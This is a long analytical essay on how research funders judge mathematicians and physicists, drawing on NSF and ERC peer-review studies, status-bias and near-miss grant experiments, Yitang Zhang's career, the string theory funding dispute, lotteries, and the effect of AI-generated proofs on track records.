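The number of Fields medalists among former members reflects both whom the Institute selects and how much the stay helps them. Suppose 70% of the world's best young mathematicians spend some time at the Institute, and the stay has no effect on any of them. About 70% of Fields medalists would still be former members, which is 42 out of 60. Kaysen claimed in 1976 that every leading mathematician who was able to spend time at the Institute had done so. If he was even roughly right, the list of medalists would look much as it does whether or not the stay helped anyone's work.

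The Institute also reports that members often describe their stay as one of the most productive periods of their careers. They may be right, and they know things about their work that outsiders don't. But many people choose to visit when they have a promising project and need time to finish it, so they would probably have had a good year elsewhere too. The Institute is also less likely to publicize the accounts of members who had a bad year.

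Stern's (1964) history of the Institute mentions a 1955 bibliography of works by its professors and members from 1930 to 1954. Unlike a list of prizes, the bibliography could show how much they published and perhaps how many of them published very little, though not what they would have published if they hadn't come to the Institute.

To estimate that, someone would have to compare applicants whom the professors only just accepted with those they only just refused. No such comparison appears to have been published. The Institute's administrative records stay closed for 30 years, according to the Shelby White and Leon Levy Archives Center, so selection rounds from the mid-1990s and earlier may be open to study if the files include the professors' rankings. Mathematicians who narrowly miss a place often get a good post elsewhere, so the comparison would measure the Institute's benefit over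 such a post. Its benefit over a heavy teaching job might be much larger.

Choosing the applicants likely to do the best work at the Institute can mean passing over those who would gain most from a place. Suppose one applicant has a 90% chance of doing significant work at the Institute and an 85% chance at her own university, where she teaches very little. Another has a 50% chance at the Institute and a 20% chance at a college where he teaches four courses a term. Professors who look for the best work during the stay will choose the first applicant, and will usually be proud of the result. But a place would raise the second applicant's chance by 30 percentage points, six times as much as the first's.

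## How much weight do record and reputation carry, and do they predict good research?

Ten years of good theorems are harder to fake than a research plan, which a helpful supervisor can improve. But a record also reflects luck, coauthors and earlier funding, and newcomers have almost no record. The weight a funder should give the record depends on how well it indicates ability compared with the proposal.

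### How much should a record count?

Statisticians have a standard method for combining two imperfect measurements. Suppose applicants differ in ability, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that about 16% of them are above 1 and 2% are above 2. The funder can't see ability directly. It gets one reading from the record and another from the proposal, and each reading equals the applicant's ability plus a random error. Call the variance of that error the noise. The funder's best estimate of ability is then

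estimate = (record ÷ record noise + proposal ÷ proposal noise) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ record noise + 1 ÷ proposal noise).

Each reading counts in inverse proportion to its noise. The funder knew before reading anything that most applicants are near the average. The 1 in the second bracket represents this knowledge and pulls every estimate towards 0.

Suppose an established mathematician's record has a noise of 0.5 and the proposal has a noise of 2. The second bracket is then 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the record gets a weight of 2 ÷ 3.5, or 0.57, and the proposal gets 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.14. The record of a newcomer with one or two papers might have a noise of 8. With the same proposal noise, the bracket is 1.625, so the record gets a weight of 0.08 and the proposal gets 0.31.

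Now suppose both applicants have a record reading of 1.5, and the funder supports anyone whose estimate reaches 1.

| | Established applicant | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the record | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Weight on the proposal | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Proposal reading needed | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Chance of reaching it, given the record | 50% | about 6% |

The newcomer with one excellent paper needs a far better proposal than the researcher with ten, even though their records look equally good and the funder has no prejudice. This is because a single excellent paper is much more likely to be a fluke.

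If the newcomer's estimate does reach 1, the funder is still less sure about the newcomer, who therefore has a better chance of being exceptional. In this example, the probability that ability is above 2 is about 10% for the newcomer and 3% for the established mathematician. A funder that cares mostly about rare, outstanding results should therefore prefer the newcomer when the estimates tie, and might sensibly do so even when the newcomer's estimate is slightly lower.

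The model assumes that errors are bell-shaped and that the funder knows how noisy each reading is. Nobody has measured that noise in mathematics, so the numbers above are only illustrations. The model also treats ability as fixed, although people run out of ideas or move to subjects that suit them better. It ranks applicants by ability rather than by how much difference the money would make to them.

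Its most doubtful assumption is that the errors in the two readings are independent. A mathematician's proposal usually grows out of a recent theorem, as Williams's did, so one lucky breakthrough can improve both readings. A reviewer who rates a plan higher because of the name on it also counts the record twice. In either case, the funder will be more confident in established people than the evidence justifies.

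### What influenced NSF reviewers in 1975

In the mid-1970s, critics in Congress accused the NSF of running an "old boys' system" in which eminent scientists approved one another's grants. Stephen Cole, Leonard Rubin and Jonathan Cole tested the charge in a study that the National Science Board (1977), the NSF's governing body, reprinted in a report to Congress. They interviewed 70 people involved in peer review, read more than 250 proposals with their reviews, and analysed 1,200 applications from fiscal year 1975 across ten programs, including algebra, solid-state physics and fluid dynamics.

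The NSF told its reviewers to consider past performance as well as the proposed research, so an applicant's record could properly have had a strong effect on ratings, but the researchers found a weak one. Nine characteristics of the applicants, including their citations, papers, age, department and earlier NSF funding, together accounted for only 11% of the variation in individual ratings. Citations to recent work accounted for 6% on their own. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each proposal, the nine characteristics accounted for 16% of the variation. In nine of the ten programs, reviewers from top departments were not especially lenient towards applicants from other top departments.

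Program officers mostly followed the ratings, funding 92% of applicants with high average ratings and 10% of those with low ones. An applicant's record made some further difference, mostly among those with medium ratings. In that group, the NSF funded 61% of those who had held one of its grants in the past five years and 41% of those who hadn't. Overall, 74% of applicants in the highest-ranked departments were funded, compared with 38% of those in unranked departments or outside universities. But a department's rank had almost no effect once ratings were taken into account, so any advantage it gave, deserved or not, came through the reviews.

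Reviewers in algebra disagreed least, with a typical spread of 0.31 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.69 in ecology and meteorology. This may be because they gave nearly everyone similar grades, rather than because mathematicians recognise good mathematics when they see it. When the researchers allowed for each field's average rating, they found little systematic difference between fields. They pooled all ten programs to estimate the effects of record, so the 11% and 16% are not specific to algebra.

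Mitroff and Chubin (1993), in *Peer Review at the NSF*, thought the study's conclusions were too reassuring. The nine characteristics left 89% of the variation in ratings unexplained, and the study had no independent measure of how significant or original the proposals were. They also argued that reviewers can't separate their opinion of the work from their opinion of the person, and that an applicant's standing would matter most when a proposal was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. The 20-point advantage of earlier grantees with medium ratings fits that expectation, although program officers may have known that those people had used their last grant well.

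### Would other reviewers have chosen the same proposals?

If ratings depend heavily on which reviewers happen to read a proposal, no characteristic of the applicant can explain much of the variation. The Coles and the statistician Gary Simon therefore ran a second study, published in 1981, in which new reviewers rated proposals that the NSF had already decided on. *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes the design. The researchers took 25 funded and 25 declined proposals from each of the solid-state physics, chemical dynamics and economics programs, but left out algebra. Each proposal had about four reviewers in each round.

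The new ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the NSF's decisions. Half the proposals had been funded, so coin tosses would have reversed about half the decisions. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

Harnad objected to the word "reversal". The researchers had ranked proposals by average rating and counted those that moved between the top and bottom halves, but program officers also read the comments and used their own judgement. Many of the moves were probably small and near the middle. He also argued that the count added nothing to a less dramatic result, the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which was 0.62 in solid-state physics and similar in the other two programs. He is right about that, because if both sets of ratings follow bell curves, a correlation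 of 0.62 by itself implies that about 29% of proposals will change halves.

The correlation is also more useful than the count, because it allows a rough estimate of what happens when money is scarcer.

| Share of proposals funded | Winners a second group would also choose | Same figure if both groups chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 30% | 59% | 30% |
| 10% | 40% | 10% |

The second row is close to the NSF's success rate in mathematics in the late 2010s, and the third is close to the ERC's today. These estimates apply a result from physics in the 1970s to other competitions and leave out panel discussions and interviews. Even so, when only one applicant in ten gets a grant, reviewers who do far better than chance could disagree about most of the winners.

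Harnad pointed out that more reviewers would help. By the standard formula, using eight reviewers instead of four would raise the correlation from 0.62 to about 0.77, and using two, the NSF's new minimum, would lower it to about 0.45.

Disagreement among reviewers also affects how to interpret the first study. If average ratings from two equally reliable groups of reviewers correlate at 0.62, about 62% of the variation in those ratings reflects something both groups noticed, and the rest depends on who the reviewers were. The nine characteristics accounted for 16% of the total variation, or about a quarter of the part that reviewers agreed on. This comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different samples, but it suggests that record and standing mattered more to reviewers' shared judgement than the first study implied.

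Garfield's *Refereeing and Peer Review* (1993) reports that Jonathan Cole attributed the reviewers' disagreement to reasonable differences over the quality of past work, the methods, and the importance of the subject. The researchers had expected more consensus in physics than in the social sciences and didn't find it. They also tried hiding the applicants' identities, but removing every clue made the proposals almost unreadable.

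More recent evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In a detailed simulation of NIH review, Pier and colleagues found no agreement between reviewers who scored the same proposals, as UW–Madison reported in 2018. Mathematicians may agree more, but algebra's low spread in 1975 doesn't establish that they do. The 2020 committee of visitors was still asking the NSF to find out whether two groups would put the same proposals at the top.

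### The same paper under different names

Status bias means rating the same work higher because its author is well known. The Coles' correlations couldn't reliably detect it, since eminent people may write better proposals. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested for it directly by showing reviewers the same finance paper under different names.

Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote the paper with Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student. According to Palan, in *What's in a name?*, Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, but both worked at Chapman University, so their affiliation gave reviewers no reason to prefer either. The team invited some 3,300 researchers to review the paper, naming Smith in some invitations, Inoua in others, and no author in the rest. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% of those who saw Smith's name agreed to review it,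 compared with 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's and 30.7% of those who saw no name.

People who agree to review a paper because of a famous name might also be more lenient. To rule this out, the team took reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave them a version that listed only Smith, only Inoua or no author. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

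The reviewers may have been reasonable to treat the author's record as a clue if they were unsure whether an argument held up. But an editor asks referees for their opinion of the paper, and can look up the author without their help. If the referees rate a paper higher because its author is famous, and the editor also takes that fame into account, the author benefits twice. A grant panel can make the same mistake, which is one reason the ERC requires reviewers to score the project before they look at the applicant.

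Double counting probably hurts newcomers more than it helps established applicants, because the assessment of a newcomer depends more on the proposal. In the model above, marking down a newcomer's proposal by one unit lowers the estimate by 0.31, while marking up an established applicant's proposal by one unit raises it by 0.14.

The experiment used one paper and about as large a difference in fame as anyone could arrange. Most applicants for a mathematics grant differ much less in fame. A referee of a mathematics paper can check the proof, whoever wrote it, but a proposal has no finished proof to check, so the applicant's name may have more influence. There seems to be no such experiment on mathematics proposals.

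Famous institutions seem to matter less than famous people. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six fields, including astronomy, to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence of bias. An abstract is short and the ratings had no consequences, so this result doesn't contradict the finance experiment. But *The present and future of peer review* reports that reviewers at a computing conference who could see names and affiliations favoured top universities and companies as well as famous authors. Computer science is closer to mathematics than finance is, but these reviewers were also judging finished papers rather than proposals.

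### When early luck becomes a record

Even unbiased reviewers can mistake luck for ability if luck has already affected the record. An early grant pays for students and time, which lead to papers, which help to win the next grant. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. But the best applicants would also win repeatedly in a fair system. To separate the two explanations, researchers compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Their scores were nearly equal, so chance largely decided who got the money, and later differences between them mostly reflect the effects of winning.

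*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol and colleagues, 2018) compares narrow winners with near misses among recent PhDs who applied to a €2 billion Dutch grant program. The narrow winners later received more than twice as much research funding as the near misses. Narrow winners from 2000 to 2008 were also 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a summary of the study. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that one cause was that near misses applied less often afterwards. In data from several funders and countries, early winners were also more likely to win again, according to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*.

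For mathematicians who were once near a funding threshold, a professorship and a list of grants partly reflect which side of it they fell on, though an outsider would take them as signs of a strong mathematician. This luck doesn't average out over a career as ordinary random error would, because each grant makes the next more likely. Bol therefore questioned whether funders should treat earlier grants as evidence of merit. Theorems are safer evidence, though a grant can also give a mathematician more time to prove them.

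But winning a grant doesn't seem to make people's papers better. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, both groups published at about the same rate over the next ten years, but in the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners'.

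Wang and colleagues concluded that the setback itself had improved the near misses who persevered. Another possible explanation was that failure drove out the weaker scientists, since a near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. To test this, the researchers removed narrow winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still did better. A separate statistical test supported the researchers' conclusion but only just reached the usual standard of significance, so the improvement is less certain than the absence of any benefit from winning.

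A British study of early-career medical awards, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, supports the same conclusion. Winners later brought in more research money than non-winners, but overall their academic output was no different. Women who won did gain more citations and influence than women who didn't.

All this evidence is from medicine or from many fields pooled. Narrowly missing a grant may do less harm in mathematics, because a mathematician with a permanent post can keep working without one, while a biologist may have to close a laboratory. For a mathematician between temporary jobs, it could do as much harm as in biology, because a grant can decide who gets the next post.

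### Do good ratings lead to good research?

Predictive validity is how well a judgement made before funding matches the quality of the research that follows. It is hard to measure because, as Faherty (2026) complains in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, researchers have no widely accepted, rigorous measure of quality. Most studies currently count citations instead. Faherty welcomes the Office of Metascience that the NSF announced in September 2026, which could experiment with ways of funding science.

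The largest such study, also from medicine, is Li and Agha's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, which covers more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores led to better outcomes, even among investigators with similar publication and grant histories, institutions and career stages. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. The reviewers evidently saw something that the track record didn't show, perhaps in the proposal itself. A medical funder that ranked people by past papers alone would therefore lose information.

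The study covered only funded grants, so it doesn't show how rejected applicants would have done. The economist Ginther and her coauthor studied an NIH training fellowship for which officials sometimes departed from the reviewers' ranking. They found that peer review predicted good science and later independence better than the officials' discretion did. They also warned that comparisons around a funding threshold can mislead when funders don't strictly follow the scores. This is a problem for any near-miss study of the NSF, because its program officers rearrange the panels' rankings.

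The figure for mathematics is rough and much older. The National Science Board identified some 85 significant advances over about 20 years in mathematics, astronomy, chemistry and the earth sciences. The NSF had wholly or partly supported half of those in mathematics, which was more than its share of the money for basic research in the field. This may have happened because the NSF chose well, because its grants helped, or because most leading mathematicians had some NSF money whatever they were working on.

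The Board also found that, across the four fields, only about half of the advances came directly from an explicit research proposal. The others arose unexpectedly or from a general line of research. For these, even a panel that judged plans perfectly would have had no plan to judge, and would have had to rely on what it knew about the people.

### What became of the ERC's projects

The ERC has asked experts to judge finished research directly. *The ERC pioneering years* describes how the ERC took a random sample of about 40% of the individual grants from its 2007–2013 competitions and had each one assessed two years after it ended. Twenty-five expert panels made the assessments between 2015 and 2022, each with three or four members and outside specialists where necessary. Nobody could assess a project they had helped to select. The evaluators read the original plan, the grantee's final report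 and the publications, and used citation data only as support.

| Verdict | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Scientific breakthrough | 20% |
| Major scientific advance | 58% |
| Incremental contribution | 20% |
| No appreciable contribution | 2% |

The ERC defined a breakthrough strictly, as work that changed accepted ideas or gave a field new ways to make discoveries. Its report mentions breakthroughs in pure and applied mathematics, statistics, mathematical physics and the foundations of computer science, but gives no percentages for mathematics. It describes András Stipsicz's project in Budapest, which settled long-standing conjectures in topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. In the panel that covers particles and forces, most breakthroughs began in low-energy experimental physics, some with a strong theoretical component. The report gives no separate figure for theorists.

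The evaluators also judged about 65% of all projects to have been high-risk and high-gain, compared with 83% of the projects that produced breakthroughs. So about 26% of the high-risk, high-gain projects produced breakthroughs, compared with about 10% of the others. This supports funding bold projects, but the evaluators already knew how each project had turned out, and they may have judged the breakthroughs to be riskier because they succeeded.

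Established researchers with Advanced Grants produced slightly more breakthroughs than holders of Starting Grants. Long records may still help predict good research, even though the gap is small. If panels weigh the evidence sensibly, they will fund a newcomer only when an exceptional proposal makes up for the thin record, and the two groups of winners should then do about equally well.

The evaluation doesn't support the ERC's conclusion that its selection system worked, because nobody assessed the applicants whom the panels rejected. If 20% of them would also have made breakthroughs with the same money, the panels did no better than random selection. If only 5% would have, the panels did an excellent job. In both cases, the evaluators would have reported the same 20% breakthrough rate among funded applicants.

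The ERC went from nearly 300 grants in 2007 to 900 in 2013, and the share of breakthroughs stayed roughly the same. The ERC takes this as a sign that Europe has many more excellent projects than it can fund. It could equally mean that panels can't tell which projects will succeed once proposals are above a certain standard. If panels could reliably put the best proposals first, we would expect the share to fall as they funded further down the list, unless the field of applicants had also improved. The ERC would have good grounds to ask for more money in either case, but in the second it would have less reason to rank the strongest proposals so finely.

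## Whom and what do these methods miss?

The ERC's evaluators looked only at research that its panels had funded. A funder's mistakes about people it turned down or never heard from are harder to find. Reviewers may overlook an able person with a thin record, and a funder can reduce that risk by consulting more or better experts. But if a whole field is wrong about which ideas are promising, consulting more of its experts will make the funder more confident without correcting the error.

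### Yitang Zhang before 2013

The twin primes conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Until 2013, nobody had proved even that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed number. Then Yitang Zhang, a lecturer in his late fifties at the University of New Hampshire, proved it for 70 million.

Zhang was one of the top mathematics students at Peking University, but after his doctorate at Purdue in 1991 he could not find an academic job. According to Quanta Magazine's *After Prime Proof, an Unlikely Star Rises* (2015), he says his supervisor never wrote him a recommendation letter, and the supervisor says Zhang never asked for one. For about seven years he did odd jobs, including bookkeeping for a friend's Subway sandwich shop. In 1999, former classmates helped him get work teaching calculus at the University of New Hampshire. According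 to Wilkinson's *The Pursuit of Beauty* (2015), his head of department had to remind him from time to time that the post wasn't permanent. By 2010 he had published one paper and posted online a flawed attempt at another famous problem. Neither profile mentions a research grant.

A panel would probably have disliked his plan as well as his record. In 2005, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that a fixed limit on the gaps would follow from slightly better information about remainders. If you divide each prime up to a large number *x* by a smaller number *d*, the remainders that share no factor with *d* should occur about equally often. Mathematicians could prove this, on average, for *d* up to about the square root of *x*, and the 2005 method needed *d* to go only a little higher. Enrico Bombieri, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec had got past the square root in the 1980s,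 but under conditions that didn't fit the method.

Iwaniec told Wilkinson that they had tried to relax these conditions, failed, and begun to think there was a natural barrier. Zhang got around it by using only values of *d* with no large prime factors. Goldston explained in Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013) that this weakened the 2005 method slightly but made it more flexible. If Zhang had proposed this approach in 2010, the best-qualified reviewers would have been people who had already given up on it, and they could reasonably have turned him down on the evidence they had.

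### Checking a proof and spotting its author

Zhang sent his proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* on 17 April 2013. The journal accepted 37 of the 915 papers it received that year. One early reader told the editor that the proof would be fantastic if correct, but warned that Zhang had posted a wrong paper before. Iwaniec first thought he might postpone reading it, because so many such claims had failed. Friedlander, in *Prime Numbers*, recalls that several experts thought the proof might be right but suggested that someone else check it. Friedlander and Iwaniec also refused at first. They agreed on 4 May, checked every line, and sent a favourable report on 8 May.

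Being unknown may have delayed Zhang's paper at the journal by a few days, but it had kept him out of research posts for two decades. The referees could judge the proof without judging him. A funder trying to spot him in 2010 would have had to predict an idea that he didn't have until July 2012. Even the Institute for Advanced Study, where Friedlander and Iwaniec checked the proof, invited him as a member only after he had produced it. "Nobody knew him," says Peter Sarnak, a professor there, in the institute's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey*.

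No funder could have two of the world's leading specialists spend four days on every applicant. But the editor had first asked for a few quick opinions on whether the paper looked serious, and a funder could ask for similar opinions on a short piece of unpublished work from people with thin records. This might not have found Zhang. A specialist who read his flawed preprint might have noticed how much he knew, or only that the proof failed.

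### Why famous cases can't give a rate

Zhang's story shows that universities and funders can miss someone, but not how often they do, because we hear only about the overlooked people who succeed anyway. One famous case suggests that there were about two overlooked people if half of them succeed, but there may have been a thousand if only one in a thousand does.

The string theorist Michael Duff draws the opposite conclusion from equally poor evidence. In *String and M-theory* (Duff 2011), he says he deletes the stream of emails he gets from amateurs with theories of everything. He answers the worry that he might overlook a genius by saying that it hasn't happened in forty years. But he would find out that he had overlooked one only if that person later succeeded without his help.

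A funder also needs to know how many people with records like Zhang's in 2010 would go on to prove something important. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose there are 2,000 such people and 5 would succeed. Giving each a grant the size of Williams's, $210,000, would cost $420 million, or $84 million per success. If a quick screening could reduce the 2,000 to 100 and keep 4 of the 5, the cost would fall to about $5 million per success. A funder could begin to estimate the true figures by giving small grants to a random sample of people with thin records and following their work for ten years or more.

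Zhang may not have needed a grant by 2010. Deane Yang, a mathematician whom Wilkinson interviewed, points out that a reliable calculus teacher can keep the job for years and has a lot of time to think. Someone seeking tenure has to publish often, which would have discouraged spending three years on one problem. Zhang probably lost more in the 1990s, when by his own account he didn't really keep up his dream of mathematics. A modest, secure job then might have helped him more than a project grant later.

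Overlooked people may also find it harder to become known as Zhang did. Other mathematicians reduced his limit of 70 million to 246 by 2014, and Julia Stadlmann recently reached 240 (Lewulis, 2026, *Clusters of primes revisited*). Within days of her paper, AI companies had lowered it to 186. Terence Tao, who had led the effort to reach 246, then imagined that such companies had existed in 2005. In his story, they quickly push the limit into the low hundreds, most mathematicians leave the subject, and Zhang remains unknown (retold in 梦晨, 2026, *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*).

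### Did string theory get too large a share?

String theorists replace the point-like particles of ordinary physics with vibrating strings, hoping to combine gravity with quantum mechanics. If the strings are as small as most theorists expect, no foreseeable experiment could observe one directly. The people who work on the theory are therefore the best able to judge its consistency and explanatory power.

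In 2006, the physicist Lee Smolin and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit each published a book arguing that string theory had largely failed and was taking too many posts and too much money. They blamed this partly on how physicists judge one another. String theorists wrote many of the recommendation letters and sat on many of the committees, so they could favour people who shared their view of what was promising. Smolin gives nearly as much space to this sociology as to the science, according to *Trouble with Physics?* (2007), a review of his book. In *Strung Out*, Lindley notes that string theory's pioneers had struggled to find posts, but that it had since become hard to get a job in a leading department without doing string theory.

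Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, gave one of the most careful replies to Smolin and Woit in *Guest Blogger*. He accepted that social pressures exist and that it is worth asking whether young physicists get enough encouragement to think in new ways. But he thought Smolin and Woit had mostly mistaken a difference of scientific judgement for a social problem. He argued that string theorists included strong-willed people who had done important work elsewhere in physics and could have left, yet specialists in cosmology and particle physics were moving into the field. In *Polchinski Review at American Scientist and Cosmic Variance*, Woit disagreed with much of this but called it a serious and reasonable response.

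The few figures in the argument are poor. A British newspaper review of Smolin's book claimed that only three of hundreds of research appointments at American universities since 1990 had gone to people outside string theory. Duff easily refuted this by pointing out that the last two permanent appointments in theoretical physics during his time at Michigan had both gone to physicists who were not string theorists, as had 7 of the 12 faculty appointments in his department at Imperial College London since 1990.

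But these are two departments that Duff happened to know, and he doesn't say what the other physicists worked on. Smolin wanted more support for rival theories of quantum gravity. If all seven at Imperial studied something else, such as lasers or the early universe, string theorists could still have held every post in quantum gravity. A useful count of posts or grants would cover many departments, include only people working on the same questions, and compare applicants of similar ability.

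*String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) replies to Smolin that string theorists had little funding at the start and attracted more people when they got good results. Rival approaches now have at least as much money as string theory had then, so they should also attract people if their results are good enough. This argument is fair, but it assumes that physicists on different sides agree about what counts as a good result, which the paper questions. The paper also notes that string theorists who moved to another field would be publicly admitting that they thought their theory had failed. That weakens Polchinski's argument that they would leave if they lost faith in it.

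More recent writers still disagree. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in a 2018 book that the pursuit of mathematical beauty had led physics astray. *Lost in Math?* (2019), a largely sympathetic review, replied that reasonable people will always differ about such programmes and that there can be no definitive reasons to reject one. According to *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021), some string theorists now agree with the philosopher Richard Dawid that physicists can make progress through theory alone.

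### What would count as evidence?

One of Dawid's arguments is that physicists have looked hard for another theory that does as much as string theory and haven't found one. Duff similarly challenges critics to produce a better alternative. The strength of this argument depends on how many people have looked. Suppose a good rival exists and each physicist who searches has a 2% chance of finding it within a decade. A hundred searchers would all fail only 13% of the time, so their failure would be strong evidence that there is nothing to find. Five searchers would all fail 90% of the time, even though the rival exists. If string theorists' judgements have kept the number of searchers small, they can't also treat the lack of a rival as strong support.

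Still, a very uneven split can be sensible. Suppose string theory has a 60% chance of being the right approach and one rival has a 10% chance. If an approach is right, each person working on it has a 2% chance of completing it within a decade. The split that gives the best overall chance of success depends on how many researchers there are:

| Researchers in total | On string theory | On the rival |
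|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 105 | 97 | 8 |
| 200 | 144 | 56 |
| 400 | 244 | 156 |

The first 89 or so researchers should all work on string theory. By then it is crowded enough that another person would add just as much to the rival, so newcomers should divide equally between the two. Even someone who thinks string theory is six times as likely to be right should therefore want a large field to support alternatives. But the table depends on the 60% and 10% estimates that each theory is right, and Polchinski and Smolin disagree about judgements of this kind.

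Some evidence doesn't depend on those judgements. Funders could send reviewers two versions of the same proposal, one presented as string theory and the other as a rival approach, much as the finance experiment changed the author's name. This would work only for problems that both approaches share, such as the entropy of black holes. If string theorists rated the rival version much lower and physicists from neighbouring fields didn't, that would support Smolin's charge. So would many students choosing other approaches once those offered equally secure jobs.

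String theorists can point to researchers with no stake in the theory who find it useful. Mathematicians awarded Edward Witten a Fields Medal in 1990, and nuclear physicists have used the theory's mathematics to model the hot plasma produced when heavy nuclei collide. A panel should credit this as good evidence that the work has value. It is weaker evidence that strings describe gravity in our universe, and it doesn't show how many people should work on the theory. Both sides could also write down which theoretical problems they expect to solve in ten years and let mathematicians and physicists from other fields judge the results.

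### Separate money for unconventional physics

The Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) supports work on the foundations of physics and cosmology that is "unlikely to be supported by conventional funding sources". The cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre started it in 2005 with money from the John Templeton Foundation. In its first round, in 2006, it gave about $2 million to 30 projects, an average of roughly $67,000 each. A grant of that size could pay a theorist for a year or so, or free a professor from some other work, but it couldn't build a research group to rival string theory.

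FQXi mainly addresses the risk that a field's experts all make the same mistake. It asks its expert reviewers to look for unconventional work on fundamental questions, so a proposal doesn't have to beat string theory proposals on string theorists' criteria. It can also reach overlooked people, since it has funded researchers without university posts and run essay contests that anyone can enter. But researchers still have to apply, so it could miss someone as quiet as Zhang.

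Its best-known grantee is probably Garrett Lisi, a physicist with a doctorate but no university post. In 2007 he proposed a theory of all particles and forces based on E8, a large and intricate symmetry group. Smolin called the work "fabulous", and newspapers compared Lisi to Einstein. Jacques Distler and Skip Garibaldi then proved that his construction could not contain the known particles, because those particles distinguish left from right in a way the construction does not allow.

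Duff tells this story as a warning about mavericks, but a fund for unconventional ideas should expect most of them to fail. One grant of this size is weak evidence about FQXi, whether it fails or succeeds. Newspapers portrayed Lisi and Zhang in much the same way, as outsiders who astonished the experts, and it took other people checking the mathematics to tell the two cases apart.

FQXi's grantees have published papers and given talks, but that doesn't show whether the fund finds good ideas that other funders miss. Nobody seems to have followed up on its rejected applicants or checked how many of its grantees could have got money elsewhere.

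### Drawing lots

Some funders now choose partly at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, may fund the best ones directly, and draw lots among those they can't choose between. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. Its reviewers decide only whether an idea is viable and potentially transformative, and every proposal that passes enters the draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation, which funds mathematics among other subjects, draws lots only among proposals close to the funding line. The British Academy began a trial of partial lotteries in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences.

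Lotteries are a response to the disagreement among reviewers that the Coles and Simon measured. Suppose 20 proposals are competing for the last 10 grants. A panel could spend an afternoon picking 10 that each have a 21% chance of an important result and rejecting 10 that each have a 19% chance. If the funder drew lots instead, the average chance would be 20%, and it would lose a tenth of one important result on average. A lottery would also prevent the panel from settling close calls by reputation.

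Applicants seem to tolerate the lottery. Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed people who had applied for Explorer Grants between 2013 and 2019, and of the 126 who replied, 63% supported the lottery and 25% opposed it. Only 40% wanted lotteries for other kinds of grant, and 37% were against. Previous winners were more supportive than losers. Most applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their proposals, so it may not save as much work as its supporters hope. The British Academy has reported a more diverse pool of applicants since its trial began, although other changes could have contributed. These findings don't show whether lottery winners do better or worse research than the people a panel would have picked.

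A lottery helps overlooked people only if they apply and get past the reviewers. The Swiss version would probably not have helped Zhang in 2010, because a panel would have placed him well below the funding line. The New Zealand version might have, if mathematicians had run it and judged his plan viable. Someone who reaches the draw every year, with a 50% chance each time, has an 87.5% chance of winning at least once in three years, so bad luck is less likely to end a career.

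Lotteries do much less to correct errors that a whole field shares. If nearly all the reviewers think an approach is hopeless, they will reject it before the draw. The funder can lower the standard for entering the draw, which lets in more unconventional ideas along with more bad ones, or it can have people from neighbouring fields decide who enters.

A funder can also measure a grant's effect more reliably with a lottery than by comparing narrow winners with near misses, because chance alone decides who wins the draw. To find out whom its reviewers miss, the funder would have to go further and give a few grants at random to applicants those reviewers had rejected.

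## Does a record of theorems still show ability when AI can prove them?

Yitang Zhang had published almost nothing before his proof about prime numbers was confirmed in 2013. The proof showed that he was very good at mathematics, because nobody could have written it otherwise. Funders have long inferred ability from theorems in the same way. Theorem production has been the field's main measure of achievement for decades, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises an October meeting of 32 mathematicians.

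A mathematician who published a hard theorem had normally found the idea, proved that it worked and understood why. These are different abilities, but funders didn't need to test them separately, because hardly anyone could find such a proof without understanding it. AI models can now find the idea and prove that it works, so the person named on the paper may have done neither.

AI can make a major theorem much weaker evidence of its author's ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are exceptional. Without AI, 20% of the exceptional applicants and 1% of the others prove a major theorem, so 20 of the 29 people with such a theorem are exceptional. With AI, the shares rise to 60% and 40%, so only 60 of the 420 people with such a theorem are exceptional, or one in seven.

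### Proofs that nobody had to understand

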